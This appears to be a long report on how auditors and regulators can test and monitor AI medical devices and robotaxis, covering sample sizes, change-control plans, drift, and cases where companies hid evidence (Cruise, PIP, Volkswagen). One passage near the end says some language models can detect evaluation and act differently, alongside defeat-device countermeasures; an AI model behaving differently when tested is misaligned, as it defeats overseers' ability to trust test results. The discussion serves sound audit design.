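Testers can avoid most of this work by picking 138 known bleeds from an archive and adding a few hundred normal scans. They have to assume that the archived bleeds are as hard to see as those in everyday practice. That assumption is doubtful if they searched the archive by diagnosis, because the search would leave out every bleed that the radiologists had missed.

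Measuring whether patients do better takes far more people. If 20% of patients with a bleed die within a month and the software would reduce that to 19%, a trial would need about 25,000 patients with bleeds in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 2% of the people scanned have a bleed, hospitals would have to scan about 2.5 million people to find that many patients. This partly explains why so few AI devices have been tested in a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, although products with a larger effect would need much smaller trials.

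### How many records?

The same arithmetic limits an auditor who reads files. If 2% of the scan software company's release records lack a required test, and the auditor draws 30 records at random, the chance of drawing at least one bad record is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

A sample of 30 records will more likely than not contain no bad ones. The auditor would need to check 149 records to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad record. An auditor who overlooks half of them has only a 26% chance of finding one in a sample of 30.

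A company with one bad record in 50 might be reasonably well run, so missing that record may not matter much. If neglect were widespread and a fifth of the records were bad, the sample of 30 would almost certainly include a bad one. But spot checks are nearly useless for finding the single release in 1,000 that skipped a test and then harmed someone.

Auditors sometimes don't need to sample. A computer can compare the date of every release with the date of its test in a few seconds, which leaves them more time for questions that take judgement, such as whether the test was any good.

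### Simulation, scenarios and near misses

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't prove safety by test driving alone and would need other methods, including simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. They warned that some uncertainty would remain even then. Each method reduces the miles needed by adding an assumption.

Simulation lets engineers test dangerous situations without driving the uneventful miles between them. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles. A fleet would have to drive ten billion miles to meet a million such cut-ins, but a computer can simulate them in days. If 50 of the simulated cut-ins end in a death, the estimated risk is 50 in a million for each cut-in, or 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. The estimate is accurate only if dangerous cut-ins are as frequent and as varied as the engineers assume, and if the simulated cars and drivers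 behave like real ones. If the simulation leaves out glare that blinds real cameras and makes a fatal crash ten times more likely, the estimate is ten times too low. Simulating another ten million cut-ins would make the estimate more precise but would not correct that error.

Engineers check a simulator by staging some of the same events on a track. If 100 staged cut-ins all turn out as predicted, the simulator could still be wrong on up to 3% of cut-ins, by the rule of three. The safety claim depends on outcomes that occur in 0.005% of cut-ins, so the possible error is 600 times as large as the risk. Comparing exact braking distances gives more information than checking only whether a crash occurred, and it can expose a bad model quickly, but only for the kinds of cut-in that engineers have staged.

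Scenario coverage means listing the kinds of situation a car can meet and testing each kind. Ten factors such as light, rain and road layout, with five settings each, make nearly ten million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings, which is enough if each fault depends on only one or two factors. These tests can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet road and a cyclist towing a trailer.

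A company can at least estimate how incomplete its list is, using the Good-Turing method. The chance that the next situation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of situations recorded. If engineers have recorded 10,000 situations and 50 kinds appear only once, about 0.5% of future situations will be of a new kind. The estimate assumes the cars will keep driving in the same sort of places, and it does not show how dangerous the new situations will be.

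Near misses are useful because they are far more common than deaths. If there were 1,000 near misses for every death, a fleet with an average death rate would have 96 near misses in under nine million miles, enough to estimate its near-miss rate to within 20%. To estimate its death rate from that, regulators would have to assume that a robotaxi's near misses turn into deaths as often as a human driver's do. They may not, because a computer reacts quickly and may be able to pass closer to other cars without more danger. The count could also be too low, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will not log a near miss with that pedestrian, however close it came. Cameras outside the car, such as those on Austin's school buses, avoid this problem.

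### FDA's paper on generative AI devices

Generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, makes medical testing even harder. In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on it in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and sets no requirements. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

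Software testers have traditionally tried a representative sample of inputs and checked the outputs. In *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, Eglovitch (2026) quotes the FDA as writing that the range of both for generative devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The main obstacle is probably that nobody has a random sample of what patients will type into a medical chatbot next year. The size of the range is less of a problem, because a random sample of 138 bleeds gives the same margin of error whether hospitals scan ten thousand people or ten million. A chatbot may also answer the same question differently on different days, and a clinician has to judge whether each answer was safe.

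The FDA is considering an approach loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A maker would first run its finished product through benchmarks, which are fixed, reusable sets of test questions, and then confirm the results clinically. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the options for clinical confirmation, including past patients' data, actors playing patients, and "shadow deployment", a silent test alongside normal care. The FDA is also considering letting independent third parties run the benchmarks and hold the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This would make it harder for a maker to train its product on the answers.

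A high benchmark score is weak evidence that a medical AI rarely gives dangerous answers, because exam questions include the relevant facts, while patients may leave out an important symptom. A car's score on a test track is weak evidence of safety for a similar reason, since the track is simpler than real roads.

The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, for example by having clinicians review a sample of the device's answers. If clinicians read 300 conversations a month and found nothing dangerous, up to 1% of all conversations could still be dangerous, or 10,000 a month for a product with a million monthly conversations. To support a claim that at most one in 10,000 is dangerous, they would have to review 30,000 conversations, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Another AI model could screen every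 conversation, but someone would first have to show that it catches the dangerous answers clinicians would catch. Lenz adds that in practice the FDA has been reluctant to accept less evidence before sale in return for more afterwards.

The FDA's framework for generative AI medical devices drew more than 500 comments, which disagree widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to testing for general "competency" in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants tests of the specific tasks a device is meant to do, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and asks the FDA to consider needless referrals as well as missed emergencies. Testing specific tasks would help with the statistics, because testers can count failures on a defined task. But each task needs its own sample, and a device that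 passes ten separate tests may still fail in a conversation that mixes the tasks.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want makers held responsible for safety and performance, because makers are best placed to evaluate the tools. An older dispute concerns whether the FDA needs new methods. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

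The FDA has not committed to any amount of evidence. It suggested that requirements could rise with a device's independence and the harm a wrong answer could do. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not describe how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring. The FDA asked commenters to suggest sample sizes.

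### Linking cheap measures to real harm

Benchmarks, simulations and near misses all replace harm with something easier to count, and medical researchers have learned to distrust such substitutes. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial found that they more than doubled the death rate.

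The dispute over testing would be much easier to settle if researchers knew which easily collected measures predict harm. For robotaxis, they could record near misses and simulated crash rates for every fleet, city and software version, publish the number of injuries they expect, and count the injuries over the following year. Even a fleet with 80% fewer injuries than human drivers would have about 15 per 100 million miles, so a few large fleets could provide enough data to test these predictions within a few years. If versions with twice as many near misses later caused about twice as many injuries, a regulator could act on near misses within weeks of a release. Testing whether the same measures predict deaths would take billions of miles, and therefore data from many companies.

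For generative AI, researchers could test a dozen products on the same benchmark, run them all in shadow deployment, and have clinicians who don't know the scores count the dangerous answers. If products that score 95% give as many dangerous answers as products that score 80%, the FDA should not approve anything based on that benchmark. For the scan software, the measure to validate is the time between scan and treatment. One very large trial could establish how many lives are saved when treatment starts an hour sooner, and makers of later bleed detectors would then only have to show that their products speed up treatment by that much.

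## Does an audit still hold after an update or a move to a new site?

An audit describes a product and a company as they were when the auditor examined them. The Congressional Research Service notes that FDA reviews devices on the assumption that they will stay largely unchanged afterward. That assumption is reasonable for a steel hip implant, but an AI product's performance can change when its maker replaces the software, or when the patients or roads change while the software stays the same.

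If a company releases a new version every six weeks, eight or nine versions will come out between a European notified body's yearly visits, and 26 during the three-year life of a driving company's safety certificate. Findings about the company's procedures should last longer than a test result, because procedures such as complaint handling usually change less often than the software. But a single release can introduce a serious fault while the procedures stay the same, as one of Waymo's releases did in August 2025.

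Regulators have traditionally made the company apply again whenever a change could significantly affect safety. This keeps a reviewer involved, but it also delays improvements, and a company may leave a mediocre model in place to avoid the paperwork.

### FDA's predetermined change control plans

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) describes another route open to device makers. The maker submits a plan listing future changes along with its application. Once FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

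A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change and the performance the maker expects from it. The modification protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and links each risk to the tests that should control it.

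One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the scan software. The program checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows some changes but not others.

| Change | New application? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new X-rays to raise sensitivity to a stated level | No | The plan lists it, and the new version passed the planned tests |
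| Make the program work with more models of X-ray machine | No | The plan lists it, and tests showed equivalent performance |
| Use the same X-rays to train it to find collapsed lungs as well | Yes | The plan does not mention collapsed lungs |

The collapsed-lung feature needs a new application even though it is as accurate as the original. This is sensible because no reviewer has considered the consequences of missing a collapsed lung, which differ from those of missing a misplaced tube.

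A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the maker departs from the protocol. In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software for a patient group named in its plan, but has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one it promised. The company would need a new application. A company that ignores its plan is generally selling the device illegally.

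The FDA will also consider plans that let software retrain itself automatically or adapt to each hospital. It suggests that makers limit how much automatic updates can change the software. Such products would be especially hard to audit, because 50 hospitals could be running 50 different versions.

### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve, made by the American company IMVARIA, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only a CT scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by IMVARIA staff, reports results from running both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, with three more patients correctly identified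 as having the disease, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%.

The plan required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. Version 2 passed easily, since the plausible change in sensitivity ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. But the margin is so generous that a version scoring four points worse than version 1 would probably have passed this comparison too, although it might have failed the minimum targets that the plan carried over from the original device.

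Testing both versions of IMVARIA's software on the same 300 patients is a good way to compare them, because any difference in results must come from the software. But the patients enrolled in registries and trials between 2005 and 2018, so the test doesn't show well how either version performs today. If IMVARIA tests ten more versions on these patients, it will also gradually learn what works on them in particular.

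US law limits how much change plans can worsen the problem of weakening comparisons between devices. A rival that claims equivalence to a device with a plan must compare its product with the version from before any planned changes. Rivals can use the updated version for comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later application.

### What an inspector can check afterwards

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had one of these plans. The researchers call this a missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. The other 751 devices can still change, because makers can document minor updates themselves and apply again for major ones.

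The researchers found a testing protocol for 83% of the plans. For the rest, about one in six, a hospital may be unable to learn how the maker will test updates.

FDA does not intend to re-review the adequacy of changes that follow an authorised plan, so much of the later checking falls to inspectors. Change control is one of the six areas they cover. An inspector can pick an update and check whether the plan lists it, whether staff finished the tests before release, whether they used the pass marks FDA authorised, and whether the company told users. The inspector can also ask whether the company tracks injuries by software version and can restore the previous version. An inspector cannot tell from these records whether the pass marks were high enough.

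Inspectors can catch unauthorised changes. FDA investigators inspecting ICU Medical in Minneapolis found that the company had significantly changed its infusion pumps and sold them without seeking proper clearance (RAPS, 2025). The company had recorded the changes in its own risk analysis, and undocumented changes would have been much harder to find.

For the highest-risk devices, an FDA inspector who thinks a change needed permission must try to get FDA's product reviewers to agree before listing it on Form 483. If they have not agreed by the end of the inspection, the inspector leaves the change off the form, raises it with the company verbally and sends the documents to the reviewers. This protects companies from mistaken accusations, but anyone who later reads only the form could miss the most important finding.

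The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the maker defined the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. One notified body might accept "periodic retraining on new data" while another requires numerical pass marks.

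### Software versions in cars

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, sets rules for software updates in countries that use type approval. A vehicle maker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update management system. The maker can assign an identification number (RXSWIN) to the software that matters for each approval, and an inspector can read this number from the car. The maker keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, along with data for checking that nobody has altered them. An inspector can therefore compare the software in a robotaxi at the depot with the software in the register.

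Before each update, the maker must assess and record whether it affects an approved system, changes a value set in the rules, or adds a function the car did not have at approval. If the update affects the approval, the maker must return to the authority, which can accept the change or ask for more tests. The RXSWIN changes only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same RXSWIN may run different software versions.

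The maker is the first to judge whether an update matters, and this is the weak point. Adding motorway driving to a city robotaxi obviously needs approval. A retrained model that predicts other drivers slightly differently adds no function and may not change any value specified in the rules, but it could alter what the car does behind a stopped school bus. An authority that reads the update records can see that engineers classed the change as minor, but not whether they were right.

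The UN's new driving rules assume that the software does not learn on the road, which makes them stricter than the FDA's policy on self-updating devices. A company can still record what its cars encounter, retrain the model at its offices and release it as a new version. The United States has no vehicle approval that must be extended after an update, so a robotaxi company can update its fleet when it chooses.

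### Drift and a changed patient mix

Version control does not help when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. Yoo and Bailey's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists the causes of drift that FDA has identified, including new kinds of patients, changing patterns of disease, changes in the systems that supply the data, and cyberattacks. Road conditions can also change after engineers have finished training a driving system, for example if electric scooters become common in the city where it operates.

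Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 head scans a year and 4% of them show a bleed. A trauma centre then opens nearby and takes most of the serious injuries, so the share of scans showing a bleed falls to 1%. The scan software still detects 90% of bleeds and raises a false alarm on 10% of scans without one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 400 | 100 |
| True alarms | 360 | 90 |
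| False alarms | 960 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 27% | 8% |

More than one alarm in four used to be for a real bleed. Now only one in twelve is, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. Sensitivity and specificity have not changed, so an auditor who repeated the maker's test would find nothing wrong. In practice, sensitivity would probably fall too, because the remaining bleeds are likely to be smaller. If it fell to 70%, under 7% of the alarms would be true.

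Moving software from one hospital to another can change its results in a day. Epic's updated sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different health systems. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that this kind of decline in performance can go unnoticed for months.

### Methods for detecting drift

The most direct method is to check a sample of the software's answers against correct diagnoses, but this takes experts' time. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs they can detect without knowing the correct diagnoses.

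One option is to monitor the data a model receives. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using data from about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They compared incoming data with earlier data, so they could detect shifts without waiting to learn who died. They found harmful shifts linked to the type of hospital, how patients were admitted, and laboratory tests, among other factors. Retraining the model when they detected drift improved its predictions during the Covid-19 pandemic.

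A hospital could also check a product by comparing its answers with those of other software. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained a group of models to do the same job as a commercial bleed detector and compared their answers with the detector's on 2,919 head scans. Disagreement was a sign that a doctor should trust the detector less on that scan. The method works without access to the product's internals, so a hospital could use it without the vendor's help. But models trained on similar scans may miss the same bleeds, and the comparison would not reveal those errors.

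Counting alarms takes even less work. In the example of the new trauma centre, alarms would fall from about 110 a month to 90. A simple chart would show that drop within a few months, but not whether the cause was fewer bleeds, more missed bleeds or a new scanner.

All of these monitors also raise false warnings. If a hospital checks 20 features of its data every week, and each check has a 5% chance of a false warning, staff will get an average of one false warning a week. They may soon treat the warnings as carelessly as they treat the software's alarms.

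### Repeated validation at each hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose a more thorough remedy in *External Validation of AI Models in Health Should Be Replaced with Recurring Local Validation*. They argue that a good result at other hospitals does not show that a model will work at this one, so each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test at intervals. For the scan software, a hospital might run a silent test for a few months, choose an alert threshold from the results, and test again after each major update or change of scanner.

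This is the right test for a hospital deciding whether to rely on a product. It cannot fully replace external validation, because regulators must decide whether to allow a product on the market before most hospitals have it, and buyers need some basis for choosing which product to trial.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety problems, risk and bias, and staff training. The two organisations recommend that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a product, check it locally, and monitor it more closely the more it influences patients' care. They also announced plans for a voluntary certification.

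A certificate of this kind would mostly confirm that a hospital has a monitoring process and that staff follow it. A hospital could earn one while its bleed detector was getting worse, if the process sampled too few scans to reveal the decline. The evidence that Joint Commission accreditation itself improves outcomes is inconclusive, so the certification should not be assumed to improve them. Publishing each hospital's measured results would make it much more informative.

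Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work. *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports that while federal regulation stalls, American states are moving quickly to set up sandboxes, programmes in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

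Britain already has a national sandbox for medical AI, called the AI Airlock. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency launched it in 2024 to learn with companies and hospitals which rules work in practice. The first group of products included a service from Newton's Tree that monitors AI tools across several hospitals, which let the regulator study drift detection directly. But products in a sandbox get far more expert attention than usual, so a method that works there may still fail in an ordinary hospital where nobody is assigned to it.

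### Models that hospitals build themselves

Some large teaching hospitals build their own models, which are poorly suited to rules written for companies that sell devices. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued in 2026 that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

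The strongest argument for treating hospital-built models separately is that the hospital can deal with drift itself. A teaching hospital that built its own bleed detector has the engineers, radiologists and patients in one organisation, so it can retest the model every month and repair it without waiting for a vendor. But it would also be checking its own work, and its leaders may be reluctant to switch off a model their colleagues built. Any framework should therefore require someone outside the development team to run the tests. It should also limit sharing, because a rural clinic that borrows the model would be using one built elsewhere, just as it would with a commercial product.

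### Small hospitals

The main objection to local validation is that most hospitals are not academic medical centres. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey in which 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have made these checks.

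More funding would not give a hospital more cases to test the software on. If a hospital takes 1,000 head scans a year and 2% of them have a bleed, it has 20 bleeds to test on. If the software finds 18, its true sensitivity at that hospital could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Estimating it to within 5 percentage points would take about seven years, and the maker would have replaced the software many times by then.

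Small hospitals could pool their results with similar hospitals, or have a larger hospital or the vendor do the work. A small hospital could also, on its own, keep 200 old scans with known diagnoses and run them through the software after every update. This would quickly expose a faulty installation or a badly broken version, but not a change in the patients.

### Periodic audits or continuous monitoring

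Supporters of continuous monitoring point out that if a fault starts at a random time, a yearly audit will find it six months late on average. Supporters of periodic audits answer that monitors produce numbers without explanations, and that an outsider has to ask why nobody acted on the last warning.

How much sooner continuous monitoring would catch a fault depends on how large and sudden the fault is. Suppose a hospital sees 100 bleeds a year and checks the software's result for each one. If a new scanner setting cut the software's sensitivity from 90% to 50%, staff would need about eight bleeds to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, so they would probably know within a month or so. If sensitivity fell only to 80%, they would need about 80 bleeds, which would take more than nine months. For slow or modest losses at a single hospital, continuous monitoring may be hardly faster than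 a yearly audit.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would install a copy of the scan software at 40 hospitals, hiding its output from doctors so that no patient would be at risk. They would secretly introduce faults into the copy, such as an outdated version, a wrong scanner setting or a gradual loss of sensitivity. Half the hospitals, chosen at random, would have continuous monitoring, and the other half would have a yearly visit from an outside auditor. The researchers would record how long each fault went unnoticed, how many false warnings staff had to handle, and what each method cost. If the monitors found most faults within weeks, auditors could spend their visits checking how companies and hospitals respond to warnings. If the auditors found faults that the monitors missed, regulators would have good reason to pay for both.

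## Can auditors see the evidence and trust it?

Yearly audits and continuous monitoring both depend on evidence that is mostly held by the company. The company may withhold something important, or select genuine records that are misleading without the rest. It may also prepare the product or the premises so that the auditor sees behaviour that stops when the visit ends. Investigators have documented all three problems, in cases involving a robotaxi, a breast implant and a diesel car.

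### What Cruise told regulators about a dragged pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. It hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

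Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had told the authorities. In a report that Cruise (2024) made public, the firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or sent | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, meeting on 3 October | The full 45-second video, but the connection kept failing | Nothing |
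| NHTSA, written reports | The full video, on the afternoon of 3 October | Nothing in the first two reports; a mention in the third, on 3 November |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), meeting on 3 October | Several Cruise employees remember the full video; the DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped | Nothing |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video | Cruise employees say they discussed it fully |
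| Journalists | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman | Nothing; a statement said the car stopped immediately after the impact |

Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team decided to play the video and wait for questions. During the meeting, someone from Cruise or NHTSA said that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Nobody from Cruise said that the car had done this. NHTSA's staff found out when they watched the copy of the video that Cruise sent them that afternoon.

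About an hour after sending it, Cruise filed its written crash report. The form calls for details from before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the report said afterwards that they had not known about the dragging. A week later, the same paralegal filed an update reporting nothing new.

The DMV's next request shows how a company can select evidence without falsifying any of it. On 10 October the DMV asked for nine camera views, starting a minute before the impact. Three days later, Cruise brought a nine-minute video from six cameras to a meeting. The missing views included those from the low front cameras, which showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. Cruise staff blamed technical problems for the different format, and uploaded the nine-camera video the same day after officials insisted. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's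 permit for driverless cars.

An official at the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxis, said that the commission received the full video only on 19 October, two weeks after requesting it, and that Cruise had not offered it before. Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that the commission had declined an offer to see it.

### What Cruise later admitted

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It also concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead the regulators. But the firm did not interview them, so its account of the disputed meetings rests mainly on what Cruise employees remembered and wrote down.

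Ten months later, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, says the company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and that prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement within three years. A company that wants to end a criminal case may accept wording it would otherwise dispute, so the admission does not prove what any individual employee intended. It is still a much more serious account than the report Cruise had commissioned, although that report contained most of the damaging facts and prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing it.

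Cruise also paid a $1.5 million civil penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. The state commission added its maximum penalty, which Claims Journal (2024) gives as $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). The three penalties total about $2.1 million, and losing the permit almost certainly cost Cruise far more. Britain's new law goes further by making it a crime for a self-driving company to withhold safety information.

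One practical lesson for auditors is to ask for the original recording as well as the company's description of it. Another is to ask an open question, such as what the car did between first touching the woman and being switched off, because Cruise's staff had prepared to answer questions but not to volunteer information.

### PIP's silicone and the announced visits

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for that use. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008. In those years it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants, according to the findings in the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

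TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes how PIP deceived the auditors. PIP gave them a design file, production records and manufacturing instructions for the approved gel, and hid everything related to the unapproved gel. The auditors therefore received a complete and consistent set of documents. TÜV Rheinland adds that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants.

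Comparing the amount of gel bought with the number of implants sold could have exposed the fraud without anyone cutting open an implant. A company that sells 50,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 15 tonnes of gel a year. If the approved supplier's invoices cover only 5 tonnes, two thirds of the implants must contain something else.

For more than a decade, courts have considered whether TÜV Rheinland had a duty to make such a check. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that the device law of the time did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it ruled that they must stay alert and take all necessary steps when evidence suggests that a device breaks the rules.

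France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, applied that ruling in 2018. TÜV Rheinland's side had said it checked PIP's raw-material records, which is hard to reconcile with the findings in the German case. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that, in the French court's view, anyone who had checked those records should have investigated further. In 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found an "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP bought and the implants it made, and ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

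In 2023, the Cour de cassation overturned all or part of several conflicting appeal rulings and sent the matter to a court in Lyon. In 2024, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, it decided that the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections or inspections prompted by the circumstances. In the criminal case, the courts treated the certifier as a victim of PIP's fraud.

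If an auditor's duty begins only when they see something suspicious, it may never begin for an auditor who doesn't open the invoices. EU device law now requires unannounced visits, which make it harder for a company to remove evidence from the factory floor before auditors arrive. These visits would be less effective against a company whose files are false all year round, so the auditor also needs records created by someone else.

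Software companies leave such records too. Suppose the maker of the scan software reports testing two versions of its model on the test scans. The auditor can compare that with the bill from the company that rents the maker computing power. If the bill covers 30 training runs, the maker needs to explain the difference. The labelling firm's invoices can show how many scans the radiologists marked, and when.

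### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests, using software that detected a test and turned the full emissions controls on only while it lasted. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports that in normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. According to Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, the company admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars in the United States.

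Volkswagen's software could easily recognise the official emissions test because the test followed a published routine. On a test stand, a car's wheels spin at set speeds while nobody steers. The software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between test and road emissions by fitting measuring equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

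Comparing digital fingerprints of the software would not have caught this, because the laboratory tested the same version that was in customers' cars, and that version was written to behave in two ways. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the EPA responded by telling all manufacturers it would add evaluations to look for such software.

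A driving system could be built to recognise a test track from satellite positioning, and a bleed detector could be built to recognise scans from a widely used test set. No robotaxi or device maker is publicly known to have done this. Some language models can detect when they are being evaluated and may act differently as a result, even if no engineer designed them to. The maker of a medical chatbot could therefore submit it for testing in good faith and still get a misleadingly good result.

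To guard against systems performing differently when tested, testers can make tests hard to distinguish from ordinary use. They can mix test scans into a hospital's normal workload, or follow a robotaxi through the city without telling the company which car they have chosen. They can also compare test results with records from ordinary use. If a car gives cyclists 1.5 metres of space on the test track but 0.9 metres on the street, someone should investigate the difference. Hidden and varied tests are harder to repeat exactly, so regulators also need some fixed tests to compare products fairly.

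### Levels of access to a model

Even when nobody is cheating, auditors and companies argue about how much of the model the auditor may see. For the scan software, the levels of access are as follows.

| Access | What the auditor sees | What it helps to check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | An alert or no alert for each scan | Missed bleeds and false alarms | How close each decision was |
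| Scores | A number for each scan, such as 0.48 when the alert threshold is 0.50 | Calibration, and the effect of moving the threshold | What in the image produced the score |
| Internal activations | The numbers that the model's layers calculate between the image and the score | Whether the model reacts to something irrelevant, such as a hospital's label in the corner | Where the model learned to do so |
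| Training data and logs | The scans the model learned from, and records of its training and use | Leaks between training and test data, and failures in service | Anything the company did not record |

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether more access to a model makes a better audit, and whether more data or computing power can substitute for access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how deep each probe's access to the model went, how many queries it had, and how large the probe was, which stood for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

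In one task, the probe had to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between the model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers built 1,650 small models for this, each with five inputs. Going from a few queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Giving the probe access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and an auditor can estimate averages by collecting more outputs.

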